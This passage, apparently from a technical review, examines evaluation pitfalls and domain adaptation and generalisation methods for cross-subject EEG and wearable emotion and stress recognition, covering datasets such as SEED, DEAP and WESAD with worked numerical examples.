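EEG signals differ recognisably from person to person. The survey *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* (2026) warns that when segments from all participants are pooled and shuffled before being split into training and test sets, a model can score well by memorising who each person is. This is most damaging in medical diagnosis, where each person is either ill or healthy throughout, so identifying the person is enough to predict the diagnosis.

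In SEED and WESAD, every participant goes through every state, so identity alone does not help a model predict the state. It does help when the labels are self-reports. In DEAP, the share of videos in the high-arousal class varied between viewers, so a model that recognises a viewer whose share is one standard deviation above the mean can always answer "high" and be right 74% of the time. Identity also helps when the same signal means different things in different people. A model that can tell Anna from Ben, the two viewers with opposite gamma responses, can apply the right rule to each. These benefits apply to enrolled users but not to new people.

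LOSO tests a model on a new person, but not necessarily on new clips. Everyone in SEED watches the same clips, and each clip determines its label. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A Novel Experiment Setting for Cross-subject Emotion Recognition*, pointed out that it is therefore unclear from a LOSO score whether a model recognises the emotion or the clip. They trained on some people and some clips, then tested on a different person watching different clips. On DEAP, new clips lowered accuracy for arousal but hardly affected it for valence. On SEED-IV and SEED-V, scores were generally higher when the test clips had also been used in training.

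Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, applied a stricter test to three published networks, using SEED and FACED, a dataset of 123 people watching 28 clips. A simple classifier trained on the networks' internal features could identify the clip being watched at six to fifteen times the chance rate. They then compared accuracy on new people watching new clips with accuracy on new people watching familiar clips, using the same amount of training data. Every network was less accurate on the new clips, by 2 to 44 points after a correction for flaws in the test procedure. One network's uncorrected accuracy at telling positive from negative clips fell from 81.8% to 61.0%.

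Xu and Plataniotis attribute the loss of accuracy to memorisation and treat it as a minimum, because the networks' feature extractors had already been trained on data from every clip. "Memorisation" may be a little strong. Two sad clips can evoke different feelings, so a model with few examples of sadness could fail on a new one. Either way, the accuracy does not carry over to new material, though the size of the loss varied and one network lost only 2 to 5 points.

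WESAD has only one stress task, so nobody can run this test on it. But a result from Oliver and Dakshit (2025), *The Personalization Gap in Wearable Stress Detection*, suggests that it has the same problem. They trained a separate model on each chest signal and tested it by LOSO. Single axes of the movement sensor gave 75% to 80% accuracy on three classes, and skin conductance gave 75%. Movement is a poor indicator of stress itself, so the movement models were probably recognising how people sit or stand while giving a speech, reading a magazine or watching a funny film.

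### Choosing the model on the test data

A neural network's test accuracy goes up and down from one pass through the training data, called an epoch, to the next. Some researchers save a copy of the network after each epoch and report the best test score, which overstates accuracy. If ten unrelated copies each had a true accuracy of 60% and were tested on 15 clips, the best would score 79% on average through luck alone. Copies from one training run resemble each other, so picking the best of them inflates the score by less.

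In *Checkpoint Selection and Evaluation in EEG Emotion Recognition*, Suo, Wang and Li (2026) measured how much a model's score rises when researchers choose the best of its saved copies. They used the SEED dataset and a graph network from LibEER, a shared code library for comparing EEG emotion models. They picked the best copy on one set of trials and scored it on another set from the same session. Choosing among 80 copies instead of five raised the score on the first set by 6.2 points, but changed the score on the other set by −1.2 points, a difference that could be zero.

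When the training data came from a different session, part of the gain was real, as the chosen copy did 2.8 to 4.5 points better on other trials in the three SEED datasets. But choosing that copy required labels from the session it was tested on. Choosing on a separate validation session brought no clear improvement.

Xu and Plataniotis found that all three of their published methods, as released, choose the best epoch by its score on the held-out people. When they reran the training with shuffled labels, which contain nothing to learn, the networks still scored 58% to 62% on a two-class problem with new people and new clips.

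The same error can occur at other steps. When Khan and colleagues included the test data in tuning a classifier's settings, its accuracy rose from 62.5% to 84.4% on DEAP valence and from 50.5% to 77.6% on watermelon data with random labels. Selecting the most informative features on the whole dataset added about 15 percentage points on valence. LOSO does not prevent this error. The 98.6% in Liu and Ning's review came from a LOSO study that had first scaled the features and searched for the best settings on the complete dataset.

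### The new person's unlabelled recording

Many systems rescale each person's signals by that person's own mean and standard deviation. This needs no labels and is usually allowed in a LOSO test, and it can change the result as much as a better model would. On WESAD, Chai and colleagues' network without pretraining scored a macro-F1 of 0.50 when signals were rescaled with the training people's mean and standard deviation, and 0.68 when they were rescaled with the test person's. On a second dataset of 26 people, the same change lowered the score slightly, from 0.51 to 0.49.

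Chai and colleagues consider it legitimate to normalise a test person's data with that person's own mean and standard deviation, because this measures how a model performs after calibration. They object that readers often can't tell whether a study did this. Of 50 published WESAD studies, only five stated whose mean and standard deviation they used, and four of those five used the test person's own.

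They also took the mean over the whole recording, including minutes after the window the model was classifying, which a watch can't do in real time. All the WESAD participants spent about 30% of their labelled time under stress, so "above your own average" is probably a better rule for detecting stress there than it would be for someone having an entirely calm day.

### Personalised and generalised models on WESAD

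In *A Comparison of Personalized and Generalized Approaches to Emotion Recognition*, Li and Washington (2024) report a large advantage for personalised models. They trained the same network design on three different sets of people to classify neutral, stress and amusement states from WESAD's chest sensor data.

| People in the training set | Accuracy | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Only the test person | 95.06% | 91.7% |
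| The other 14 | 67.65% | 43.1% |
| All 15 | 66.95% | 42.5% |

In these figures, using a person's own data seems to raise accuracy by 27 points, but an unknown part of that gain comes from the design of the test.

Li and Washington cut the signals into windows of 64 samples, which last about 0.09 seconds at 700 samples a second. At 75 heartbeats a minute, a window covers about a ninth of a beat, so it is too short to measure heart rate or its variability. Schmidt and colleagues used 60-second windows. A 0.09-second window gives the network little more than the current level of each signal, such as skin temperature, skin conductance and the angle of the chest. These levels change slowly and can differ between parts of a session for reasons unrelated to emotion.

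The test windows also came from the same parts of the session as the training windows. Each participant went through each state once, in one continuous block. The first 70% of each block was used for training, the next 15% for validation (choosing which version of the model to keep) and the last 15% for testing. For the neutral state, the personalised model was trained on roughly the first 14 minutes of magazine reading and tested on the last three. For amusement, it was tested on the last minute or so of the funny clips. The network only had to tell three stretches of one session apart to score 95%. It was not tested on a second stressful event or on data from another day.

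Li and Washington defend the ordered split because it keeps adjacent, similar windows in the same set. It is better than shuffling, since the validation data separate training from test by one to three minutes. But the training and test data still come from the same block. *NEUROTOKEN* (2026), which audits software that uses EEG to identify which speaker a person is listening to, names an ordered 70/15/15 split within a trial as the main leak in one such system. *CoupleFlow* (2026) reports that holding out the last 10% of each trial inflates accuracy in the same field.

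On WESAD, Oliver and Dakshit trained on the first 80% of each person's data and tested on the rest. Accuracy averaged 99.9%, compared with 72.1% under LOSO. With skin temperature alone, accuracy rose from 55.0% under LOSO to 99.9%. Oliver and Dakshit warn that because WESAD has only one session per person, researchers can't use it to separate the benefit of personal data from the effect of testing minutes later in the same session.

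The other defence is that all three models were tested on the same windows. This rules out one model having an easier test, but the comparison is still uneven because the model trained on the other 14 people had no training data from the blocks those windows came from.

For six of the 15 participants, the generalised model, trained on the other 14 people, predicted almost nothing but "neutral". Its accuracy for these six was between 51.8% and 54.0%, with F1 scores of 23% to 27%. A model that always predicts "neutral" would score about the same. Neutral windows made up 51.8% to 54.0% of each person's data, so its accuracy would be about 53%. Its F1 would be 2 × 0.53 × 1 / (0.53 + 1) = 0.69 for neutral and zero for the other two classes, giving a macro-F1 of 23%.

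A second pattern appears at 83% accuracy and 62% F1. A model gets these scores if it identifies stress perfectly and labels all amusement as neutral. With the model trained on all 15 people, six participants' scores fit the first pattern closely and another six fit the second.

Surprisingly, Li and Washington's shared network did no better than the model trained without the test person's data, even though its training set included every window used to train the personalised model, plus those of 14 other people. Oliver and Dakshit's network also trained on all 15 people together and came close to 100%, although they used one-second windows and scaled each person's signals separately. Most likely, Li and Washington's shared network trained poorly, and differences between people explain only part of its result.

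Li and Washington say they did not tune the generalised models. They kept the same settings for all three models so that only the training data would differ, and they note that Schmidt and colleagues had reached 80% on the same three classes. But settings that suit one person's data may not suit data from 14 people. The gap between 95% and 67% therefore reflects the value of personal data, an easy test for the personalised model and poor training for the generalised ones. Personalisation may well help, but this comparison doesn't show by how much.

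### What a sound test reports

A sound test of a model for new users needs three groups of people. *Bidirectional Temporal Dynamics Modeling for EEG-based Driving Fatigue Recognition* (2026), for example, uses about 60% of its participants for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, with no overlap. Researchers can choose features, settings and the stopping epoch on the validation group and use the test group only once. If the model rescales a new person's signals, they should also report how much of that person's recording the rescaling needs and whether that recording comes before the predictions are made.

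The spread in accuracy should be calculated across people, not windows, and WESAD has only 15 people. When Chai and colleagues used the test person's own mean and standard deviation and windows a quarter of a second apart, their pretrained network had an accuracy of 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 70% to 85%. An improvement of two or three points on WESAD is much smaller than the width of that interval.

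An average score also doesn't show how poorly a model works for some people. Li and Washington's personalised models scored above 99% on nine participants, but 68% on participant 1 and 82% on participant 2. They published every participant's result, so readers can check the patterns above.

Finally, test scores need a baseline for comparison. *Best Practices in EEG Analysis* (2026) recommends reporting balanced accuracy, F1 or similar measures alongside plain accuracy when classes are unequal. Only 38 of Khan and colleagues' 101 papers reported any such measure, and seven reported results whose margin of error included chance without saying so. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels, as Xu and Plataniotis did, shows how much of a score comes from the procedure itself. The simplest baseline always predicts the most common class. For the three classes in WESAD, it gets 53% accuracy,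 33% balanced accuracy and a macro-F1 of 0.23.

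## Matching a new person's data to the training data without labels

Unlabelled recordings from a new user are easy to collect, because the user only has to wear the device. Unsupervised domain adaptation combines them with labelled data from other people to fit a model to the new user. The simplest method matches the mean and spread of each signal separately between the new user's data and the training data. Others go further, matching how the signals vary together, the whole distribution, or the distribution for each emotion. All of them start from P(x), the distribution of the readings, so they suit signal shift best and are much less effective against shifts in how often a state occurs or in what a reading means.

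### Rescaling by each person's own mean and spread

Per-person normalisation replaces a reading x with

z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of that person's own readings. Take the two men with resting heart rates of 55 and 75, and suppose each spends 20% of a recorded day under stress, which adds 20 beats. The first man's mean is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 75 = 59 and his standard deviation is 8. His calm readings become (55 − 59) / 8 = −0.5 and his stressed ones (75 − 59) / 8 = 2. The second man has a mean of 79 and the same standard deviation, so he gets the same two values, and a cutoff of 0.75, halfway between them, works for both. Dividing by σ also handles a difference that subtraction alone can't. If the second man's heart speeds up by only 10 beats, his mean is 77 and his standard deviation 4, and his readings still become −0.5 and 2.

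However, μ and σ depend on what happened during the calibration period. Suppose the first man calibrates the detector during a week of exams and is stressed for 80% of it. His mean is now 71, his calm readings become −2 and his stressed readings become 0.5. The stressed readings fall below the cutoff, so the detector misses all of his stress from then on. An entirely calm calibration period causes the opposite error. The readings then vary only through ordinary fluctuation, and if that fluctuation is normally distributed, 23% of calm windows lie more than 0.75 standard deviations above the mean and are wrongly classified as stress.

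If a signal has only two levels, one for calm and one for stress, and a person is stressed for a share π of the calibration period, z-scoring turns calm readings into −√(π / (1 − π)) and stressed ones into √((1 − π) / π), whatever the person's resting rate or reactivity. Two people's normalised readings are comparable only if they spent the same share of the period in each state. A long calibration period, such as the week of wear that Google's Body Response uses, makes an unusual share less likely. Laboratory datasets meet the condition by design, since every SEED participant watches five clips of each emotion per session. *IDEAL* (Wu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a system that recognises emotion from EEG and eye movements, z-scores every feature by person and session before applying more elaborate methods.

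### Matching how the signals vary together

A new user's signals can each match the training data in mean and spread but be correlated with each other differently. For example, after heart rate and skin conductance are normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, their correlation might be 0.6 in the training people and 0 in the new user. The sum of the two values would then have a standard deviation of √(2 + 2 × 0.6) = 1.79 in the training people and √2 = 1.41 in the user. If the values are normally distributed, a detector that flags any window where the sum is above 3 would flag 4.7% of the training windows and 1.7% of the user's.

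Correlation alignment (CORAL) removes this difference. A covariance matrix C lists the variance of every feature and the covariance of every pair. If x is a row of features from one training window, CORAL replaces it with

x′ = x · C_S^(−1/2) · C_T^(1/2),

where C_S comes from the training people and C_T from the new user. The first multiplication removes the correlations found in the training people, and the second puts in the user's. A classifier then trains on the transformed windows with their original labels. A later version, deep CORAL, adds the squared difference between the two matrices to a neural network's training loss, so that the network learns features whose covariances already agree.

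The user has to supply enough data to estimate C_T, the covariance matrix of their features. SEED's 310 EEG features have 48,205 distinct variances and covariances, but a five-minute recording gives only 300 one-second windows.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-aware Prototype-driven Adversarial Alignment for Cross-Corpus EEG Emotion Recognition*, compared their own method with both versions of covariance matching, CORAL and deep CORAL. They trained on one of three datasets (SEED, SEED-IV or SEED-V) and tested on another, using only the positive, neutral and negative emotions that all three share. Averaged over the six train-test pairs, a support vector machine (a standard classifier) scored 38.8% without adaptation, CORAL 40.6% and deep CORAL 42.1%, where guessing would give 33%. With all three of each participant's sessions instead of only the first, the scores rose to 40.6%,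 42.4% and 49.2% respectively. Covariance matching improved on the unadapted classifier by only two or three points in most of these comparisons.

### Matching the whole distribution

Distributions with equal means and covariances can still have different shapes. One person's readings may fall into two clumps and another's into a single hump. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole distributions. It maps each window x to a very long list of features φ(x) and measures the distance between the two groups' averages in that larger space:

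MMD² = ‖ mean of φ(x) over training windows − mean of φ(x) over the user's windows ‖².

Nobody has to compute φ. Multiplying out the square leaves only similarities between pairs of windows, k(x, y) = φ(x) · φ(y):

MMD² = (mean k within the training windows) + (mean k within the user's windows) − 2 × (mean k between the two groups).

The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)² / s), which equals 1 for identical windows and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the width s. If the training readings are 0 and 2 and the user's two readings are both 1, the means are equal, so comparing means finds no difference. With s = 1, the average kernel value is 0.51 within the training readings, 1 within the user's readings and 0.37 between the two sets, so MMD² is 0.51 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 0.77. If the user's readings were also 0 and 2, MMD² would be zero.

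An older technique, transfer component analysis, looks for a projection of the data that makes MMD small while keeping much of the variance, and then hands the projected data to an ordinary classifier. A deep adaptation network (DAN) puts MMD into the training loss instead:

L = L_class + λ · MMD².

At each training step, a batch of labelled windows from the training people and a batch of unlabelled windows from the new user pass through the same layers. The classification loss L_class is computed from the labelled batch and the MMD from both batches. The weights are then updated to reduce L_class + λ·MMD, where λ sets how much matching counts relative to accuracy on the training people.

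MMD can reach zero with the user's sad windows lying exactly where the training people's happy ones lie, because it ignores which emotion sits where. More recent systems therefore also match each emotion separately. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SDC-Net*, add up the distance for each class c:

Σ_c ‖ mean φ(x) over training windows of class c − mean φ(x) over the user's windows of class c ‖².

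The user's windows have no labels, so the network's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, are used instead. Tang and colleagues use only windows on which the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, which they raise during training. *UF-AMA* (Wang, Wang and Wang, 2026) sorts the user's windows by how confident the EEG and eye-movement parts of the network are and whether those parts agree. It also changes the weight on matching the user's data to the training data during training, so that the network learns from the labelled data first.

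Pseudo-labels are circular, however, and confidence thresholds do not always solve this problem. Anna and Ben, the two viewers from the earlier example, have identical signals but opposite links between gamma power and pleasure. A model trained on Anna gives Ben's high-gamma windows the pseudo-label "pleasant" with the same confidence as it has for Anna's. Within each class, the distance between Ben's windows and the training windows is then the same as it would be for a new user just like Anna, so it does not reveal that his link is reversed. The model is still wrong on 75% of his windows.

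### Adversarial training

MMD relies on a fixed formula for the distance between two groups. The domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) trains a second network to find whatever difference there is. It has three parts. A feature extractor f turns a window into features, a classifier predicts the emotion from them, and a domain discriminator D estimates from the same features the probability that the window came from the training people and not from the new user. The discriminator's loss is

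L_dom = − mean of log D(f(x)) over training windows − mean of log(1 − D(f(x))) over the user's windows.

If D outputs 0.9 for training windows and 0.1 for the user's, the loss is 0.21. If the features contain no information about where a window came from, D minimises the loss by outputting 0.5 every time, which gives 2 log 2 = 1.39.

Training pulls the parts in opposite directions. The discriminator's weights change to lower L_dom. The feature extractor's weights change to lower L_class − λ · L_dom, which means they raise the discriminator's loss while keeping the emotions apart. A gradient reversal layer between the extractor and the discriminator makes this possible in one ordinary training pass. It leaves the features unchanged on the way forward and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. With learning rate η, the three updates are:

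- discriminator: θ_D ← θ_D − η · ∂L_dom/∂θ_D
- classifier: θ_C ← θ_C − η · ∂L_class/∂θ_C
- feature extractor: θ_f ← θ_f − η · (∂L_class/∂θ_f − λ · ∂L_dom/∂θ_f)

Wu and colleagues measured how well the training people's features matched the new user's with the proxy A-distance, 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the error of a classifier trained to separate the two groups. It is 2 when the groups are perfectly separable and 0 when the classifier can only guess. DANN reduced it to about 0.17, an error of 46%, but the value fluctuated considerably during training. Their own system, with discriminators at three depths of the network, reached 0.002. A value that low shows that the features no longer distinguish the new user from the training people, but it does not show that features for the same emotion match across the two groups.

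### Treating each training person as a separate source

The methods described so far usually pool the training people into one group, but each person is also a domain, and multi-source adaptation keeps these domains separate. MS-MDA (multi-source marginal distribution adaptation) gives each training person a branch of the network, matches each branch to the new user with MMD, and averages the branches' predictions. With fourteen training people, matching each one separately to the new user is easier than making all fifteen people's data look alike at once. But each branch learns from only one person's labels, and the network grows with every person added to the training data.

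Maximum independence domain adaptation (MIDA) is a simpler way to achieve a similar goal. It adds a code to each window identifying the person it came from, then looks for a projection that makes the data as independent of that code as possible.

Another option is source selection, which drops or down-weights the training people who least resemble the new user and can prevent serious errors. In a training set with equal numbers of people like Anna and people like Ben, high gamma goes with pleasure half of the time, so a pooled model learns nothing from gamma. A model trained only on people like Ben would be right 75% of the time on Ben. But a selection rule that compares unlabelled signals can't find those people, because their signals look the same as everyone else's. Source selection works only to the extent that people with similar signals also have a similar relationship between signals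 and feelings.

Wu and colleagues instead add some of the new person's own windows to the training set. Three tree-based classifiers, trained on the other people, label every window, and the windows with the most confident average predictions are added with their predicted labels. The software chooses how many to add, which was about 15% of the windows for one participant and 36% for another. For 15 of the 16 participants in the third session of SEED-V, the chosen windows were closer to the new person's data than the other people's data was. For the sixteenth, the classifiers made the same mistakes at the same time, and accuracy fell slightly.

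### What alignment can and cannot guarantee

Li and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both justify their methods with a standard result about a classifier h that learns from a source S, here the training people, and works on a target T, here the new user:

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(P_S, P_T) + λ*.

A classifier's error on the new user is at most its error on the training people, plus half the divergence d between the two distributions of readings, plus λ*, the lowest total error on the training people and the new user that any single classifier of the chosen type can reach. This λ* is unrelated to the weight λ in the training losses. The divergence d is twice the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers of that type, between how often the two disagree on the training windows and how often they disagree on the user's windows.

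Ordinary training lowers the first term and alignment lowers the second, but the third, λ*, cannot be measured without the user's labels. For Anna and Ben, the divergence is zero because their signals are identical, and the error on Anna is 25%. If a prediction for a window is right for Anna with probability 75%, the same prediction is right for Ben with probability 25%. The errors of any rule based on gamma power therefore add up to 100% over the two of them, so λ* is 100%. The bound is then 25% + 0 + 100% = 125%, which is uninformative because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. The actual error on Ben is 75%. A difference in P(y | x) contributes only to λ*, so alignment cannot correct it.

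Alignment can also increase λ*. A feature extractor that gave the same output for every window would reduce the divergence to zero, but its features would carry no information about emotion. The classification loss prevents this, but it only preserves features that separate emotions in the training people. If the signal that separates the new user's emotions also identifies the user, adversarial training pushes the feature extractor to remove it.

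Wu and colleagues prove that their selected windows tighten the bound if those windows are closer to the new person's data than the training people's data is. This condition depends only on distance, so windows with wrong predicted labels can meet it and still teach the model errors.

### A user who is stressed less often

Suppose half of the training windows are stressed, but only 10% of the new user's are. If alignment succeeds completely, the features have the same distribution for the training people and the new user, so a classifier that uses them predicts stress at the same rate q for both. The predictions must then be wrong in at least |50% − q| of the training windows and at least |q − 10%| of the user's windows. These two error rates add up to at least 40 percentage points, whatever q is.

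If half of the training windows show stress but only 10% of the new user's do, matching the two feature distributions exactly makes a classifier flag the same share of windows in both groups. Its error rates on the two groups then add up to at least 40 percentage points. Training keeps the error low on the people with labels, so most of the 40 points are errors on the user's data. A classifier that is perfect on the training people flags half of the user's windows, and at most one in five of those alerts is correct.

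The user could be much better off without alignment. The detector from the earlier example, which catches 80% of stressed windows and wrongly flags 10% of calm ones, has an error of 15% on these training people and 11% on this user. The total of 26 points is possible because the detector predicts stress in 45% of the training windows and 17% of the user's. Those rates should differ, but alignment removes the difference. An aligned model with the same 15% error on the training people would be wrong on at least 25% of the user's windows. Researchers call it negative transfer when adaptation makes a model worse.

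Some systems directly assume that every class has an equal share of the windows. *HADUA* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) pushes the predictions for the new person towards equal shares. For each window, it multiplies the predicted probability of each class by the equal share, divides by that class's average predicted share, and rescales the results to add up to 1. For example, suppose there are two classes, stress and calm, and a user's average predicted stress is 10%. If the model gives a window a 20% probability of stress, the rule at full strength gives stress 0.2 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 1 and calm 0.8 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.44. After rescaling, the probability of stress is 69%, so the predicted class changes from calm to stress.

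This rule does no harm on SEED, because each participant spends about equal time on each emotion, so the rule even supplies correct information about the test labels. Benchmarks with a fixed, balanced schedule cannot reveal the 40-point problem, and a person wearing a watch through an ordinary week has no such schedule.

### Early comparisons on SEED and DEAP

Most early studies of these methods on emotional EEG used only SEED. In 2018, researchers in Singapore and Graz compared six methods on both SEED and DEAP, following each with the same classifier, logistic regression. To get three classes from DEAP, they kept three videos, one for each emotion, and the 14 of 32 participants who reported feeling the intended emotion in all three.

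In a leave-one-subject-out (LOSO) test, accuracy on SEED rose from 54.7% without adaptation to 72.5% with MIDA, which kept the training people separate, and 71.7% with transfer component analysis, which pooled them. Keeping them separate therefore added less than a point. On DEAP, accuracy rose from 39.1% to 48.9% with MIDA and 47.2% with transfer component analysis, while one of the other four methods scored 38.7%, slightly worse than no adaptation. The group's plots suggest why adaptation helped more on SEED. In both datasets, each person's windows formed a separate cluster. In SEED, positive windows tended to lie on the same side of each person's cluster, so moving the clusters together also lined up the emotions. In DEAP, the emotions overlapped within each cluster, so there was little to line up.

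In the first test of its kind on these data, they then trained on one dataset and tested on the other, using the 32 electrodes that both share. Without adaptation, accuracy was between 32.5% and 34.7%, no better than guessing. In each of six comparisons, the best adaptation method raised accuracy by between 7.25 and 13.40 percentage points, but only to between 40% and 48%.

The gains are also somewhat overstated, because the group tried 20 sizes for the reduced feature space with each method and kept the best, while the unadapted baseline had no such setting to tune. Transfer component analysis was also slow. It took about 16 minutes for one SEED participant on a desktop computer of the time, even with a tenth of the training data, and would have to be repeated for every new user.

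### How the methods fared in LibEER

By the 2020s, published LOSO accuracies on SEED had passed 90%. In *LibEER*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024) re-implemented seventeen neural networks in one code library to check such figures. The expanded 2025 version covers six datasets. They first reproduced each network in the set-up of its original paper, and their scores averaged 3.85 points below the published ones. None of the original set-ups used a separate validation set, and in such cases the library reports each network's best score on the test person at any point in training, which inflates results.

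They then tested all seventeen under one protocol. They split the people in each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, and chose the epoch that scored best on the validation group. For SEED's 15 participants, that means nine, three and three.

| Network | Adapts to new people? | SEED accuracy, LOSO (14 training people, no validation set) | SEED accuracy, three-way split |
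|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Yes | 76.29% | 44.49% |
| DANN | Yes | 77.40% | 63.89% |
| MS-MDA | Yes | 89.65% | 64.00% |
| PR-PL | Yes | 89.19% | 56.33% |
| NSAL-DGAT | Yes | 90.19% | 64.40% |
| DGCNN | No | not run | 60.87% |

DGCNN, a graph network that models relationships between electrodes, came within four points of the best result without adaptation. Its F1 score was 57.2%, against 53.4% for DANN. This advantage may come from DGCNN's design rather than the lack of adaptation, because DANN and DAN use simpler, fully connected layers. Liu and colleagues conclude that adaptation works best when added to a network that captures structure in space and time. Two recurrent networks with built-in adaptation came second and third in their overall cross-subject ranking.

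The fall of about 26 points for MS-MDA has more than one cause. Under the new protocol, the epoch is no longer chosen on the test person, and the model trains on nine people instead of fourteen, which may especially affect a method that learns a branch per person. Another result suggests that the number of people is not the main cause. On SEED-IV, which has four emotions, Liu and colleagues trained five networks on the training and validation people together and used the last epoch. Average accuracy fell slightly, from 34.5% to 32.7%, despite the extra people. However, none of the five networks uses domain adaptation, and the stopping rule also changed.

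Three people is also a very small test group. MS-MDA's accuracy had a standard deviation of 18.75 points. If that is the spread across the three people, the standard error is about 11 points, and the three-point gap between MS-MDA and DGCNN could easily be due to chance. On two other datasets, changing the random seed, which also changes who is in the test group, moved one network's accuracy by about 20 points.

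The ranking of the classifiers changed from dataset to dataset. On SEED-IV, MS-MDA had the best accuracy, 56.1% against 42.5% for DGCNN, so keeping each training person's data separate may well have helped there. DANN scored 25.6%, where guessing gives 25%. On DEAP's two-class valence task, fourteen of the eighteen classifiers, including a support vector machine, scored close to chance, between 49% and 55%. The highest reached 57.8%, and DANN was lowest at 44.3%. Adaptation cannot separate emotions that the features do not distinguish, as the 2018 plots had already suggested.

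Liu and colleagues consider the differences between people's EEG an unsolved problem, even though many of these networks include modules meant to solve it.

### The high scores of 2025 and 2026

Newer papers report much higher figures on SEED. Those described below all hold out one person at a time and use that person's unlabelled recording in training.

| System | Signals | Accuracy on SEED | What the test person supplies |
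|---|---|---|---|
| SDC-Net, Tang and colleagues | EEG | 91.85% | One session |
| HADUA, Tang and colleagues | EEG and eye movements | 94.68% | The recording under test |
| IDEAL, Wu and colleagues | EEG and eye movements | 95.69% | One session |
| IDEAL, Wu and colleagues | EEG and eye movements | 94.31% | All three sessions |

These figures are not directly comparable with LibEER's 64% because each system adapts to the recording on which it is then scored. It therefore has the complete session, with its balanced mix of emotions, before it classifies the first minute. That is possible when reviewing a finished recording, but not for a watch that has to raise an alert immediately, and the watch's data next week may look nothing like last week's. SDC-Net also creates extra data by blending windows from the same trial, for the test person as well as the others, which requires knowing where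 each film clip starts and stops.

When training stops matters as much here as it did for the older networks. In HADUA, training ends once validation accuracy has not improved for 15 epochs. HADUA's score is a fair estimate only if the validation labels come from people other than the test person.

Eye movements may raise scores by helping a network recognise the film rather than the emotion, much as the EEG networks in the earlier tests recognised familiar clips. Everyone in SEED watches the same clips, and where people look and how wide their pupils open depend partly on what is on the screen. The HADUA paper notes that light and shadow disturb eye-movement signals. Even plain DANN scored 85.7% when Wu and colleagues gave it EEG and eye movements, about eight points more than LibEER's EEG-only version under LOSO.

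The margins between new systems and old are also small. SDC-Net lists 19 earlier methods with accuracies from 80.7% to 91.1%. Its own accuracy is 0.8 points above the best of them, with a standard deviation of 6 points across participants. The accuracy given for the same method can also differ between papers. PR-PL, which matches windows to a typical example of each emotion, has an accuracy of 85.9% in SDC-Net's list. LibEER gives its published accuracy as 94.8%, but reproduced it at 89.2% under LOSO and 56.3% under the three-way split.

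Li and colleagues' tests are closer to the situation of a new user because they cross from one dataset to another and withhold a person entirely. Their system combines DANN-style training with class-by-class MMD, then adjusts the features of windows on which two classifiers disagree, since those windows lie near the boundary between emotions. When training included the unlabelled data of all the test people, the system averaged 59.2% on three classes over the six pairs of datasets. PR-PL, the best earlier method, averaged 52.5%. DANN averaged 39.9%, barely above the unadapted support vector machine, and did worse than it on two of the six pairs, by 4 and 6 points.

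In a stricter version, they adapted the system to the other people in the target dataset and kept the test person's data out of training. Accuracy averaged 56.9%, only 2.3 points lower, though it dropped from 68.8% to 55.3% on one dataset pair, SEED-V to SEED. Most of the gain from unlabelled data therefore came from adapting to the new dataset, including its equipment and film clips, rather than to the individual.

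## Learning features that carry over to people never seen

If adapting to the individual adds only two or three points, as it did in the stricter cross-dataset test, a model that needs no data from a new user may perform almost as well. Domain generalisation aims to build such a model. Researchers train on labelled data from several people, treat each person as a separate domain, and try to minimise the error on someone whose recordings, labelled or not, were not used in training.

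Learned features may carry over to new people because the training people already differ from one another. *Cross-Subject Generalization for EEG Decoding* points out that the gap between two training people can be as large as the gap between either of them and a new user. A network that removes the differences among the training people should therefore also work on a new person, and one that fails on a new person has probably not removed them. *DAMSDAN* (2025), which presents an adaptation method for EEG, instead calls adaptation with the new person's unlabelled data more effective in practice.

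### A rule that suits every training person

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so it can choose a rule that fails badly for a few people. Suppose rule A is wrong on 5% of windows for three training people and 45% for a fourth, while rule B is wrong on 20% for everyone. Ordinary training picks rule A because its average error is only 15%. Distributionally robust optimisation minimises the loss of the person with the highest loss, so it picks rule B. Which rule is better for a new user depends on how many people resemble the fourth.

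Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks instead for features whose link to the label is the same in everyone. Let f be the network's output, where a positive number means "yes" and a negative one "no", and let R_i be the average loss on person i. IRM minimises

Σ_i [ R_i(f) + λ · (dR_i(w·f)/dw at w = 1)² ].

The multiplier w scales the output and can flip its sign. If a small change in w would lower one person's loss, the derivative of that loss with respect to w is not zero, and the penalty grows.

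For example, the viewers Anna and Ben have opposite gamma responses. A model fitted to Anna outputs log 3 = 1.10 for high gamma power, a 75% probability that she feels good, and −1.10 for low gamma power, a 25% probability. The derivative is zero for Anna and (0.75 − 0.25) × 1.10 = 0.55 for Ben, so the penalty is 0.55² = 0.30. The network can avoid this penalty by ignoring gamma power, even though gamma power is informative about both viewers.

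### How HHISS prunes a network person by person

In *Human Heterogeneity Invariant Stress Sensing*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2025) start from IRM. They wanted a stress detector for people with opioid use disorder, in whom stress can trigger craving. Data from this group are hard to collect, so they trained on healthy volunteers. Their method, HHISS, uses 340 features from each 30-second window of wristband data, covering skin conductance, heart signals, skin temperature and movement.

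The first step trains a large network with IRM, treating each person as a domain. A large network can fit a small training set almost perfectly. Every person's loss and its derivative then approach zero, so the IRM penalty has almost no effect. Pruning, which sets some of the weights to zero, limits this overfitting.

Pruning needs a score for each weight θ. HHISS uses

score = |∂L/∂θ| · |θ|,

which estimates how much the loss L would change without that weight. Computed on everyone's data together, the scores mostly reflect a few people with large gradients. Xiao and colleagues therefore compute them separately for each person, keep that person's top half, and retain only the weights that are in everyone's top half.

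A weight of 0.5 with a gradient of 0.4 for one person and 0.02 for another has scores of 0.20 and 0.01. If the cutoff is 0.05 for both, the weight would be kept under a pooled score of about 0.105, but the intersection removes it because it hardly matters for the second person.

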